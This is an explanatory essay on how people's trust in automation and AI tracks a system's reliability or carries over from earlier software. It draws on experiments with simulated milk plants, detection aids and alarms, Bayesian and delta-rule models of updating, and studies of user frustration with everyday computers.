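# How Experience with Unreliable Software Shapes People's Trust in AI

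## What it means for trust to track reliability or to be carried over

Researchers who study trust in automation examine when people depend on machines that decide or act for them, and what goes wrong when they do so too much or too little. Early work concentrated on fields such as aviation, the military and industrial manufacturing, where either mistake can have serious consequences. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review from which much later work takes its definitions, gives examples of both. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. By contrast, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same problem, with the complication that almost everyone has used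 other software before they first use an AI system.

Suppose a clerk has for years filed expense claims with a program that freezes and loses entries. Only 60% of the last 1,000 claims went through cleanly. The employer now installs an AI assistant that reads receipts and fills in the forms, and it gets 95% of claims right. The clerk still types in the first week's claims by hand. Because the clerk has hardly seen the assistant work, this distrust is probably carried over from the old program, though it could be a judgment about the assistant itself.

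The clerk is invented, but the pattern occurs in real people. *Towards Designing for (Dis)Trust in Technologies for Aging* (Risvy, Theodoratos and Pradhan, 2026) reviewed 59 studies in which older adults talked about trusting or distrusting technology. In one of them, a bad experience with technology at work had left a person reluctant to trust an iPad.

Trust tracks reliability when it rises and falls because the system's own reliability does. It is carried over when experience with one system or task affects how much a person trusts another. Most people probably do some of both, so the useful question is how much of each they do, and after how much use.

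### Reliability, trust and reliance

Reliability is the share of cases in which a system does its task correctly under stated conditions. For example, the assistant's 95% might hold for printed receipts but fall sharply for handwritten ones. Trust is a person's belief or attitude that a system will do what the person needs when the outcome is uncertain. Lee and See add that the person must be vulnerable, meaning that they would lose something if the system failed. Reliance is the behavior of accepting or using the system's output instead of acting alone.

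Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, though the two often move together. They draw on the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, who argue that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so other factors can affect whether one leads to the other. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and people's confidence in their own skill also affect reliance. The clerk might say in a survey that the assistant seems untrustworthy and still accept every form it fills in, because forty claims are due by noon.

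A survey answer about trust does not measure reliance. One participant in the studies that Risvy and colleagues reviewed kept using a password manager but saved a separate copy of the passwords, explaining that "the fact that I have a back-up says I don't trust it". A usage log would have shown the continued use but not the distrust. Risvy and colleagues conclude that distrust does not reliably predict whether older adults stop using a technology.

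Researchers also make the reverse mistake of inferring trust from behaviour. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, list the usual behavioural measures, including how often people comply with a system, how quickly they decide and how much they delegate. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that studies measure well-calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often users go along with the AI's predictions. Agreement is a poor guide to trust if the person would have reached the same answer alone. For instance, a clerk who can read the total on a receipt at a glance can agree with an AI assistant about it without depending on the assistant.

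Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) tested an AI aid for power-grid operators in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*. They point out that their trust questionnaire measures perceived reliability and accuracy, which may differ from how the system actually performs. Researchers studying calibration need to measure that difference, so they need a record of what the system got right as well as a questionnaire.

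Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and that system's reliability. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between systems or situations that differ in reliability. Lee and See treat these as separate properties. Suppose the clerk uses three tools that are right 70%, 80% and 95% of the time, but expects them to be right 50%, 60% and 75% of the time. Resolution is excellent because the expected differences between the tools match the real ones, but calibration is poor because each estimate is 20 points too low. If the clerk instead expects 80%, 81% and 82%, the average is about right, but resolution is so low that the clerk will check the best tool nearly as often as the worst.

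Lee and See also distinguish trust in a whole system from trust in its parts, which they call functional specificity. The clerk may be right to trust the assistant with dates but not with currency conversion. Trust can also be more or less specific in time. It may follow short-lived changes in a system's capability or only the long-term trend.

### Where trust comes from before any use

Hoff and Bashir's (2015) model helps to locate the view the clerk had of the assistant on the first morning. The model divides trust in automation into three layers, which *User Trust Dynamics* (Yu, Conway and colleagues, 2017) describes as follows. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, and it varies with culture, demographics and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as the task, the workload, the risk and the person's mood. Learned trust comes from experience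 and knowledge of the system itself. It has an initial part, which the person has before using the system and may base on its reputation or brand, and a dynamic part, which changes as the person watches the system succeed and fail.

Years with a bad program could affect trust in this model in two ways. They could shape initial learned trust, which Lee and See say draws on experience of situations that seem similar, including experience people have only heard about through gossip. They could also shape the disposition to trust. Lee and See describe an older view, from the psychologist Julian Rotter, that this disposition is an expectation people generalise from many diverse experiences, so the clerk's bad years might lower trust in machines generally. In that case the clerk should trust the supermarket's self-checkout less, as well as the AI assistant, whereas a change in initial learned trust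 should affect only things that resemble office software. Either influence should shrink with use, since Lee and See say that a general predisposition matters most when a situation is ambiguous and less as a relationship develops.

Trust transfer theory addresses what counts as "similar". Stewart (2003), in *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web*, developed it to explain why shoppers trust unfamiliar websites. According to the theory, trust passes from a known organisation to an unknown one to the extent that people see the two as interacting and similar. The degree to which separate things look like a group is called entitativity, and once people have judged one member of a group, they tend to judge the others alike. In Stewart's experiment, a link from one website to another made people more likely to see the two organisations as similar and as having a business relationship, and those perceptions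 raised trust in the linked site. People also reported a greater intention to buy when they saw a picture of a building, which suggested that the online shop had a physical store.

Stewart and Zhang (2002), in *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of the Nature and Direction*, asked people to shop for a laptop by way of a trusted computing magazine and an unknown vendor. In a pretest with 114 usable responses, a link between the two made people perceive more interaction between them, but not significantly more similarity. Perceived interaction was associated with higher trust in the unknown vendor (a coefficient of 0.21), while perceived similarity had no detectable effect (−0.05), so interaction accounted for the whole result. If that holds beyond websites, people may trust a new AI product because its maker appears to work with a company they know, whether or not the product behaves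 like anything that company has sold.

Stewart's theory concerns good reputations, but the clerk's problem is a bad one. Risvy and colleagues found that good and bad experiences may carry over differently. In the accounts they collected, the effects of good experience mostly stayed within a brand or a type of product: people who had used Microsoft software at work were open to other Microsoft software at home. Bad experience affected how people treated less closely related technology. After someone hacked her Facebook account, one woman stopped saying passwords aloud near her smartphone. Risvy and colleagues interpreted quotations without measuring effects, and they do not present their review as a basis for generalising. Still, it is a reason to look at good and bad histories separately.

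### A test with two coefficients

These ideas fit into one equation:

trust = a + b × (reliability of this system) + c × (experience with other systems)

The equation is easiest to read if trust is the percentage of cases a person expects the system to get right, and experience is the percentage that earlier systems got right. The coefficient b measures tracking. If b is 1, people trust a system 10 points more when it is 10 points more reliable; if b is near 0, they trust good and bad systems about equally, which is poor resolution. The coefficient c measures carry-over. If c is 0.5, people whose old software worked 60% of the time trust the new system 15 points less than people whose old software worked 90% of the time, even though the new system is the same for both groups. The constant a covers everything else, such as a general liking for machines.

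A large b does not require a small c. Both can be large, if people's trust depends on their past experience with software as well as on how the AI performs, and both can be small, if trust depends on something else. The value of c could also be negative, since a merely decent program might look wonderful to someone who has had ten years of crashes.

A low b is not always a mistake, either. Some older adults in the studies that Risvy and colleagues reviewed rejected mobile phones from their families because they did not want a daughter checking on them. A more reliable phone would not have answered that objection.

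Both coefficients have to be causal. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) provides an argument for this in the case of b. It calls trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, where trustworthiness means the ability to keep to a stated "contract", such as giving correct answers. Its example is a user who trusts an AI model because it has a handsome interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so trust and reliability would rise together across many products. Yet if someone secretly made this model worse, the user's trust would not change. The paper therefore proposes measuring trust, changing the system's real trustworthiness (by handicapping the model or replacing it with one that is always right), and then measuring trust again. The size of the change in trust, which is b in the equation,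 shows how much of the trust was warranted.

Estimating c also requires an experiment, in which participants are randomly assigned to use either a good system or a bad one before they all use the same new one. Comparing people who already differ gives weaker evidence. For example, Lee and See report that pilots, who were accustomed to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. The pilots' trust may have carried over from good experience, but pilots and students differ in many other ways that could also explain the result.

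An experiment by Yu and colleagues illustrates a large b. Twenty-one people played quality inspectors in a simulated glass factory, where a warning light called the Automatic Quality Monitor flagged glasses as faulty. For each glass, participants decided whether to pass or examine it, saw its true condition, and then rated their trust in the monitor from 1 to 7. Everyone worked with four monitors for 30 glasses each and knew that each monitor was new. The first monitor was always right, and the others, in random order, were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The researchers rescaled each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1.

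Trust in each of the three imperfect monitors started at about 0.6, then diverged and settled after roughly 20 to 26 glasses. By the last five glasses, average trust in the four monitors had a correlation of 0.9996 with their accuracy.

This is strong tracking, but the correlation rests on four averages, which hide the differences between people. Rescaled ratings can show resolution but not calibration, because a rating of 0.8 does not mean the participant believes the monitor is right 80% of the time. The study also does not determine c, because every participant met the perfect monitor first and nobody started with a bad one. Finally, participants learned the truth about every glass immediately and without effort, which users of real software seldom can.

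Some questions have no such truth to learn. Benk and Sokol argue that calibration presupposes someone who knows which outputs are correct. They imagine a hiker whose AI tool correctly picks the shorter of two paths, but the path has no shelter, and when a storm breaks the hiker slips and is hurt. It is hard to say whether the hiker trusted the tool to the right degree, because the hiker cared about more than the length of the path. Similarly, b and c make sense for whether the clerk's assistant copied a total correctly, which has an answer, but there may never be an answer to whether it gave good advice about dropping a supplier.

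### How much carry-over is reasonable

At first contact the clerk has no evidence about the assistant and has to start somewhere. A standard model from Bayesian statistics, the Beta-Binomial, shows what a sensible person would do next. The clerk's prior, meaning what the clerk expects before seeing the system work, has two parts: an expected reliability m, and a weight w, which is the number of observations the expectation is worth. After the clerk has seen k correct results in n cases, the new estimate is

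trust = (w × m + k) / (w + n)

Suppose the clerk expects the assistant to be right 60% of the time and gives that expectation a weight of 10, as if the clerk had already seen 6 successes and 4 failures. If the assistant then gets 19 of 20 claims right, the estimate becomes (6 + 19) / 30, or 83%. With a weight of 40, the same prior counts as 24 successes and 16 failures, and the same 20 claims raise the estimate only to (24 + 19) / 60, or 72%. If the weight is 10 and the clerk has seen 190 correct claims in 200, the estimate is (6 + 190) / 210, or 93%, close to the assistant's true accuracy.

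The formula is a weighted average of the assistant's record and the prior. The record's share is n / (w + n), which corresponds to b. The prior's share is w / (w + n), which corresponds to c if the prior comes entirely from the old program.

| Weight of the 60% prior | Correct claims seen | Trust | Share of the record (b) | Share of the prior (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none yet | 60% | 0 | 1 |
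| 10 | 19 of 20 | 83% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 40 | 19 of 20 | 72% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 190 of 200 | 93% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 40 | 190 of 200 | 89% | 0.83 | 0.17 |

Even for a reasonable person, b starts at zero and rises while c falls. A study that measures trust after five minutes will find more carry-over than one that measures it after a month, and both results are hard to interpret unless the study also reports how long people used the system. A high c becomes a warning sign when it stays high after a lot of evidence.

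The model also helps interpret two common findings. Yu and colleagues found that failures moved trust more than successes did. The model predicts this because anyone who expects a system to work learns more from a failure. At the clerk's 83%, one more correct claim raises trust by half a percentage point and one error lowers it by almost three. Only a larger imbalance would suggest something beyond ordinary learning. Yu and colleagues also found that trust changed more slowly as people got used to a monitor, and *The more you know* (Kraus and colleagues, 2019) likewise describes early trust in a new technology as vague and quick to change before it stabilises. The formula predicts this too, because each new case counts for less as the total grows. Whether people's updating follows the formula in other respects is an empirical question, which work such as *Belief Updating and Delegation in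 Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) examines for AI systems that do several tasks.

The weight of the prior should depend on how similar the causes of failure are in the old and new systems. If the old program lost entries because the office network kept dropping, the assistant will have the same problem, and the clerk is right to carry over much of the old experience. If the cause was a bug in the old program's code, the clerk's years with it are almost no evidence about the assistant. A weight of 10 discounts the old evidence fairly heavily, since it counts 1,000 old claims as 10 new ones. With no discount, the weight would be 1,000, and after seeing 190 correct claims in 200, the clerk would still expect only 66% of the assistant's claims to be correct.

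That last figure would be correct if the assistant were the old program with a new interface, but the clerk's own observations should raise doubts about that. A program that works 60% of the time gets at least 19 out of 20 right in only about one of every 1,900 runs of 20. A reasonable person who sees such a run concludes that the two systems were never alike and throws out most of the old evidence, rather than just raising the estimate slightly. Carrying trust over is an error when the systems are not alike, or when a person keeps assuming they are after the evidence has gone against it.

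People rarely know enough about two systems to judge whether they are reliable or unreliable for the same reasons. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, argue that users who don't understand what a system can do and where it fails fall back on prior attitudes and superficial cues. In Stewart's experiment, a hypertext link was enough for trust to carry over. Such cues can lead people to trust a system too much or too little. For example, people may distrust an AI assistant because it opens in the same grey window as an old expense program that crashed for ten years.

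A bad prior can also survive even when it has little weight. The formula changes trust only when n grows, and n grows only if the person uses the system and finds out whether it was right. A clerk who never opens the assistant, or who opens it but never compares its forms with the receipts, will keep expecting 60%.

This complicates the idea that trust is warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. On the first morning the clerk knows nothing about the assistant's performance, so the clerk's low expectation is unwarranted in that sense, though it may be perfectly sensible. The problem is smaller if the clerk has outside evidence, since Jacovi and colleagues accept that trust can rest on well-designed tests or on the opinion of an expert who has examined the system. It would be more troubling if the assistant had turned out to be right only 60% of the time, because the clerk's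 expectation would then have been exactly correct for a reason that had nothing to do with the assistant. Its match with the assistant's reliability would be luck, and if the employer later replaced the assistant with a better one, the clerk, judging the same way, would not notice the improvement.

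## 1987–2004: operators learn a machine's reliability by using it

In the 1980s, factories and power plants were replacing hand controls with automatic ones. Operators became supervisors who decided when to leave a controller alone and when to take over. In 1987, the researcher Bonnie Muir proposed that this decision depends on how much the supervisor trusts the machine. Over the next two decades, researchers tested her idea by having people work with one machine, often for hours, and controlling how reliable it was.

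### The milk plant

Jieun Lee explains in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) that Muir built a model of trust in machines from two theories of trust between people. The sociologist Bernard Barber described trust as a set of expectations about other people, chiefly that they are competent and will meet their obligations. The psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna held that the grounds for trust change as a relationship matures. Partners first base their trust on whether the other's behaviour is predictable, then on whether the person is dependable, and eventually on faith, which covers situations that have not come up yet. Muir expected operators' trust in a machine to develop in the same way, beginning with what they saw it do.

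Muir and Moray (1996) tested the model in *Trust in automation. Part II*, using a simulated plant for pasteurising milk. A pump sends raw milk from a vat through a heater. Milk heated to between 70 and 85 °C counts as pasteurised, cooler milk returns to the vat, and hotter milk burns and goes to waste. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible and can set the pump's rate by hand or leave it to an automatic controller.

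The experimenters then made the pump unreliable. In Jieun Lee's later reconstruction, the pump either ran at the requested rate, ran 10% too fast every time, or strayed from the target at random, typically by about 2%. The pump's rate display could be accurate or wrong in the same two ways. The combinations gave nine versions of the plant, and each operator ran them all.

In the original experiments, operators' trust fell when the automation had faults, but not in proportion to the size of the faults. Lee and See report that a small error with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large constant one. This makes sense because an operator can allow for a pump that always runs 10% fast. Muir and Moray also found that operators used automation they trusted and monitored it less, but ran the plant by hand when they distrusted the automation.

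Muir's stages did not appear in the expected order. Faith was the best predictor of trust at first, and predictability came last. Lee and See point out that the operators had read a description of the automation's purpose before they saw it run, so they could put faith in it before they had a record to judge. When Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with twelve students in Japan, dependability was the best predictor at every point, which leaves the order of the stages in doubt.

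Trust also followed the machine's reliability less closely in the repeat. Among the nine students whose data Lee could use, average trust was 83 out of 100 with an accurate display and 75 with a randomly wrong one, but faults in the pump itself made no significant difference to trust. Some of the students could not identify the errors at all, so they could not adjust their trust in response.

### Recovery after a fault

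John Lee and Neville Moray (1992) used the same kind of plant to track operators' trust from trial to trial. After a brief fault, trust fell and took several trials to recover. During a continuous fault, trust fell until operators understood the problem and learned to work around it, then began to rise even though the equipment had not improved. The rise may have been reasonable, because a fault does less harm when operators can predict it.

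Lee and See describe these changes as exponential, meaning that each trial closes a fixed share of the remaining gap in trust. Trust therefore recovers more slowly than reliability, even without further faults. Suppose a fault lowers trust by 20 points and each good trial closes 30% of the gap. If the pump is fully repaired before the next trial, trust is still 14 points below its old level after one good trial, about 10 points below after two and about 3 points below after five.

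In Lee and Moray's experiment, trust did not recover fully. One possible reason is that operators who switch to manual control no longer see how the automatic controller performs. They can watch a warning light without following its advice, but they can see how well a pump controller works only while it is running the pump.

### Trust minus self-confidence

Trust did not settle by itself who ran the plant. In later experiments, which John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, describes, operators also rated their confidence in their own manual control. They tended to use an automatic controller when their trust in it exceeded that self-confidence. In simplified form, the model is:

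use of automation = p × (use on the previous trial) + q × (trust − self-confidence) + personal bias

Suppose a fault lowers two operators' trust in a controller from 60 to 45. One rates her own skill at 50 and takes over, while the other rates his at 30 and leaves the controller on. The model's term for the previous trial reflects people's tendency to stay in the mode they are already using.

The full model explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the plant's three automatic controllers. These figures are high, but they concern the step from trust to reliance, not b, the effect of reliability on trust.

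People can also misjudge their own skill. Lee and See cite an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens (1993) in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. In a study of a car navigation aid, errors reduced trust in the aid and use of it more among drivers in a city they knew, where they were more confident of finding the way alone.

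To test whether a human helper would make a difference, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), in *The dynamics of trust*, told some operators that a colleague was running the pump, although the same automatic controller always ran it. Trust fell quickly in both cases when performance declined, but it influenced delegation more when operators knew the helper was a machine. Lee and See suggest that operators may feel solely responsible for what a machine does, whereas they share responsibility with a colleague.

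### Misuse and disuse

Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997) named two ways reliance on automation goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation when it is inappropriate, and disuse is rejecting automation that would help.

Misuse often appears when a machine is reliable and the operator is busy. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people who had to watch highly reliable automation while doing other tasks tended to miss its failures. In another experiment, people who had nothing else to do caught almost all of them. Highly experienced pilots also tended to miss failures in later tests. Returning the monitoring task to the person for ten minutes substantially improved detection of failures afterwards.

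A missed failure proves that these people trusted too much only if more frequent checks would have been worth the effort. Moray argued that checking takes attention away from other tasks. If an engine display is wrong once in a thousand readings, a pilot who verifies every reading will neglect the rest of the flight. People who trust automation more are also not always worse at catching its failures. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected only 18.7%.

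Disuse can sustain itself because operators who don't use a controller don't see how well it works. If two operators start with slightly different levels of trust in a controller and only one switches it on, they can end up relying on it to very different degrees, even though it is equally reliable for both.

### Expecting a perfect machine

Many people start with very high expectations of automation. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues ran three studies in which students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at slides of terrain and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid also indicated whether it had detected one. The students initially considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid.

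High initial expectations alone cannot explain why a student would distrust an aid after seeing it make a few errors. Suppose a student expects the aid to be right 99% of the time and gives that expectation as much weight as 10 observed slides. If the aid then gets 18 of 20 slides right, the Beta-Binomial formula lowers the student's estimate only to (9.9 + 18) / 30, or 93%. To distrust the aid, the student has to give its errors more weight than the formula does.

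Dzindolet and her colleagues suspected that people have a "perfect automation" schema, an assumption that a machine either works or does not. An error would then show that the machine does not work. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note that later research has produced conflicting evidence about the schema. Still, according to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect aids.

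In the 2003 studies, telling students why the aid might err prevented much of the damage to trust. For example, the shading of a tree can resemble a human form, so a detector that looks for such forms will sometimes mistake a tree for a person. Students who knew the reason trusted the aid more and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted. In the equation from the previous section, the explanation raised the constant a without necessarily raising b. It made people more forgiving of errors, which is useful when the aid is good but can lead them to rely too much on a bad one.

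### Errors that cost more trust than others

Two aids can make the same number of errors but lose different amounts of trust. A detector can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real event. People who hear many false alarms respond slowly to the next alarm or ignore it, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect.

People who ignore alarms are often responding to how reliable the alarms are. Suppose a fire detector is right 95% of the time, whether or not there is a fire, and there is a fire on 10 of 1,000 occasions. It will detect 9 or 10 of the fires and raise about 50 false alarms, so about five alarms in six are false. A person who doubts its alarms has learned something true about them, but should still be very confident that there is no fire when the detector is silent, because it is wrong only about once in every 1,900 times it stays silent.

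People do adjust to this kind of reliability. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people alarms of differing reliability while they worked on another task. About nine in ten matched their response rate roughly to the share of alarms that were true, and the rest tended to answer all or none. What others say also matters. In another experiment by Bliss, people's responses slowed, but gossip that understated how common false alarms were counteracted the slowing.

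False alarms and misses affect behaviour differently. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had 32 students steer a moving target while an aid monitored a second display. Misses mainly made the students check the display more when the aid was silent. False alarms did this too, and also made the students less willing to act when the aid sounded, so they hurt overall performance more. A false alarm interrupts people and is easy to notice, whereas they may never learn of a miss.

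How easy the task looks can affect trust more than the type of error does. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) compared aids that missed targets on easy trials with aids that missed them on difficult ones. After easy misses, people trusted the aid less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help. A second experiment found similar effects for misses and false alarms. People naturally infer that an aid that misses what they can see will also miss what they can't. This inference is usually sound for a human helper but may be wrong for a machine, because the cases that are hard for a machine are not necessarily the ones that are hard for people.

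Lee and See report that a system's early reliability also affects later trust. If a system starts with low reliability, trust and reliance remain lower after it improves. Trust is more resilient when reliability starts high and then declines.

### When reliability changes during use

Recent experiments at Dalhousie University in Canada examined timing more closely. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024), people saw a pattern of blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49 and judged which colour was more common. An automated aid gave its answer, and its reliability changed in steps of ten percentage points over 300 trials. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) and *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli,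 2025) varied the design.

| Experiment | People | Reliability of the aid | Correct answer shown? | What happened to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues, first experiment | 98 | 50% rising to 100%, or the reverse | No | Fell in both groups |
| Rittenberg and colleagues, second experiment | 49 | 70% rising to 100% | No | Rose, then levelled off |
| Holland and colleagues | 80 | 50% rising to 100%, or the reverse | No | No significant change in either group |
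| Holland and Neyedli | 80 | 50% rising to 100%, or the reverse | After every trial | No change, but higher throughout in the group that started at 100% |

People trusted the aid no more, or even less, than at the start, even though it had improved from guessing to perfection. This seems to count against the idea that trust tracks reliability, but the missing feedback explains part of the result. Without feedback, people can judge the aid only by how often it agrees with them. If a person working alone is right 70% of the time, a perfect aid will agree with that person on 70% of trials and a guessing aid on 50%, so a 50-point rise in reliability raises agreement by only 20 points.

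For someone who is right 90% of the time, the same change appears as 40 points, so skilled people should find it easier to tell good aids from bad. Similarly, Rittenberg and colleagues found that reliability influenced trust more when people were more confident in their own ability. Self-confidence makes people readier to work without the aid, as in the milk plant, but if it is justified, it may also help them judge whether the aid is any good.

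Even with feedback, changes in an aid's reliability can be hard to see. In a block of 50 trials, an aid that is right 50% of the time will get about 25 correct, give or take 3 or 4, and one that is right 60% of the time will get about 30, so a person could easily overlook the difference. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* also describes a virtual-reality experiment in which people's observations of reliability changes diverged from what probability theory would predict.

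Neither point explains why trust stayed flat in Holland and Neyedli's experiment, where people saw the right answer 300 times and the aid's reliability changed by 50 points in all. They seem to have formed an opinion of the aid during the first block and kept it. Frequent feedback is evidently not enough to make trust follow reliability.

Reliance changed somewhat more than trust. Holland and colleagues recorded how often people switched to the aid's answer after first giving a different one. Switching rose by about 2 percentage points per block as the aid improved and fell by about 3 as it got worse. Over the whole experiment, switching changed by 10 to 15 points for a 50-point change in reliability, so the equivalent of b would be about 0.2 or 0.3. Even this estimate is uncertain, because the two trends differed significantly from each other but neither was clearly different from zero.

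People's final accuracy also rose and fell with the aid's reliability. This is weaker evidence, since anyone who follows an aid on a fixed share of trials will do better when the aid does better, even without noticing the change.

### How individuals update

People follow changes in reliability more closely when someone asks them about reliability directly. Hutchinson and colleagues (2022) had students classify ships with the help of an automated adviser. After each ship, the students saw the correct answer and estimated the probability that the adviser's next answer would be right. In one condition, the adviser's reliability switched between 95% and 55% every 40 ships, without warning. On average, the estimates moved towards the true reliability, but they lagged behind it and never fully caught up.

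The studies' different questions may partly explain the contrast with the Dalhousie results. Rating the statement "I can trust the automated system" calls for an overall judgment, which a person may form early and then repeat. Estimating the probability that the next answer will be right makes the person think about recent performance. Yu and colleagues found that trust ratings closely tracked reliability, but they told participants whenever a new monitor replaced the old one, so an earlier judgment no longer applied.

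Hutchinson's students also gave the latest result a lot of weight, which the Beta-Binomial formula does not allow. In that formula, a success on the first ship counts as much as a success on the hundredth. A model called the delta rule fits better:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (latest result − old estimate)

A correct answer counts as 100% and an error as 0%. If the estimate of the machine's reliability is 80% and the learning rate is 0.1, an error lowers the estimate to 72% and a correct answer raises it to 82%. Old results gradually lose influence, which is sensible if the machine may have changed.

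The version that best fitted the students overall combines two estimates, one that changes slowly and one that changes quickly. The person normally uses the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when the two are far apart. Suppose both start at 80%, with learning rates of 0.05 and 0.4, and the person switches when the gap exceeds 20 points. One error lowers the slow estimate to 76% and the fast one to 48%, so the person reports 48%. A success then raises them to 77% and 69%, and the person reports 77% because the gap is back under 20 points. Trust that collapses after an error and recovers almost at once may therefore hide a fairly stable opinion.

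The students differed widely, however, in ways the averages don't show. Among those whose answers one model clearly fitted best, the two delta rules together fitted 26% to 61%, depending on the condition. Others kept the same estimate until the evidence against it was strong, then changed it in one step. A model in which students learned nothing best fitted 7% to 47%. The Bayesian formula best fitted no more than 9%, so it is more useful as a standard than as a description of how people learn.

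Trust seems to vary in a similar way among people in experiments with an automated threat detector. Some people's trust changes roughly as a Bayesian model predicts, while others' swings widely. A third group, the "disbelievers", are the least likely to follow the detector's recommendations blindly. A single value of b for a whole population can therefore be misleading, because it may average people whose trust closely follows a machine's performance with people whose trust hardly follows it.

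### Trained operators and a single machine

Trust tracked reliability most closely where people had clear results, noticeable faults and a reason to think the machine might have changed. The milk plant largely met these conditions. In Jieun Lee's version, operators also practised for at least eight sessions and had to score 80% before the experiment began. They then worked with one plant, and nobody had assigned them to use good or bad technology beforehand. These experiments therefore provide considerable evidence about b but very little about c, the effect of experience with other systems.

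Two findings nevertheless hint at carry-over from other machines. In the model, a personal bias made some operators use automation more than their trust and self-confidence implied, and John Lee found that this bias corresponded to their general attitudes towards automation. Operators' habits also seem to have changed between the original milk plant and its reconstruction. Muir and Moray's operators left the pump on automatic for about 12% of the time, while Jieun Lee's students did so for 64%. Jieun Lee suggests that automation had become familiar in the three decades between. But the students may also have found manual control too difficult, and the two groups differed in country and in some of the plant's settings, so the comparison can't show whether the difference came from the public's experience of machines or from changes in the experiment.

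## From the 1990s: what everyday software taught its users

The milk-plant operators practised on one machine until they could run it, but most people have learned about computers less systematically. From the 1990s they used word processors, browsers and email at home and at work, often without training, and they put up with crashes and lost files. Almost none of this software was AI, but people formed their idea of how computers behave by using it, and any expectations they later brought to an AI system would have come partly from that experience.

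### How much time people lost

Ceaparu, Lazar and colleagues (2004), in *Determining Causes and Severity of End-User Frustration*, asked people to keep a diary of whatever frustrated them during at least an hour of normal computer use. Some were students, who logged their own frustrations and then sat beside other people and logged theirs. Each report recorded how many minutes the person spent fixing the problem and recovering lost work. On average, people lost about half their time at the computer.

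That figure seemed almost too high to believe. Hertzum and Hornbæk repeated the exercise in 2021 with people from a crowdwork website and found a much smaller loss (*Frustration*, 2023).

| | Ceaparu and colleagues | Hertzum and Hornbæk |
|---|---|---|
| People | 59 students and 52 people they observed | 234 crowdworkers |
| Reports required | At least three | None |
| Episodes reported | 373 | 185 |
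| Share of time lost | 48–53%, or 38–44% without the five most extreme cases | 11–20% |
| Episodes that had happened before | 74% | 84% |
| Commonest causes | Error messages, dropped connections, freezes | Slow, frozen and crashed systems |

Software may well have improved in between, but the earlier method probably inflated the reported loss. People had to report at least three episodes, and they reported 3.4 on average. One user reported losing 600 minutes to a dropped connection that had lasted 20, explaining that the internet provider had been terrible ever since it changed its service. Hertzum and Hornbæk set no minimum, and 37% of their participants got through the hour without any frustration. Their own estimate is also rough, because in 33 reports people claimed to have lost more than an hour within a one-hour session. Treating the extra hours as typing errors gives the 11%, and counting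 each of these reports as a full hour gives the 20%.

In both studies, most problems were ones that users had met before. In 2021, people could not resolve about a quarter of the episodes, and the typical episode was as frustrating as in 2004, at 7 on a scale of 1 to 9. At the 2021 rate of 0.8 episodes an hour, someone who spends seven hours a day at a computer would have five or six a day.

The diaries show how much trouble people remember having with computers, which is what would shape a prior, but neither study measured how often the software failed. Software can cause trouble without failing. A slow program still finishes its task, and a pop-up advertisement works as its makers intended. Only about half of the 2021 episodes concerned whether a system was responsive and reliable. Most of the others involved software that was hard to use or did not do what the person needed.

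### Computers break, and machines do not err

Users learned from all this trouble that computers break. In a 2001 survey of 1,255 British workers for the computer maker Compaq, which Ceaparu and colleagues describe, 23% said that crashes and other faults interrupted their work every day. People also expect the trouble to continue. When Hertzum and Hornbæk asked users whether an episode could happen again, the users said yes in 87% of cases.

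Yet psychologists also describe the opposite expectation, the perfect automation schema, which Dzindolet and her colleagues suspected their students held. In *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024) contrast this faith in untried machines with people's usual preference for watching strangers before trusting them. They add that a machine can regain some trust after an error by performing well.

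Lucas and colleagues suggest that people may trust a new machine because they think about what they could gain from it. They give the example of early ChatGPT users who believed its answers, including references to works that did not exist. The example is suggestive, but a person may copy a false reference because they didn't check it, without believing that the chatbot is perfect.

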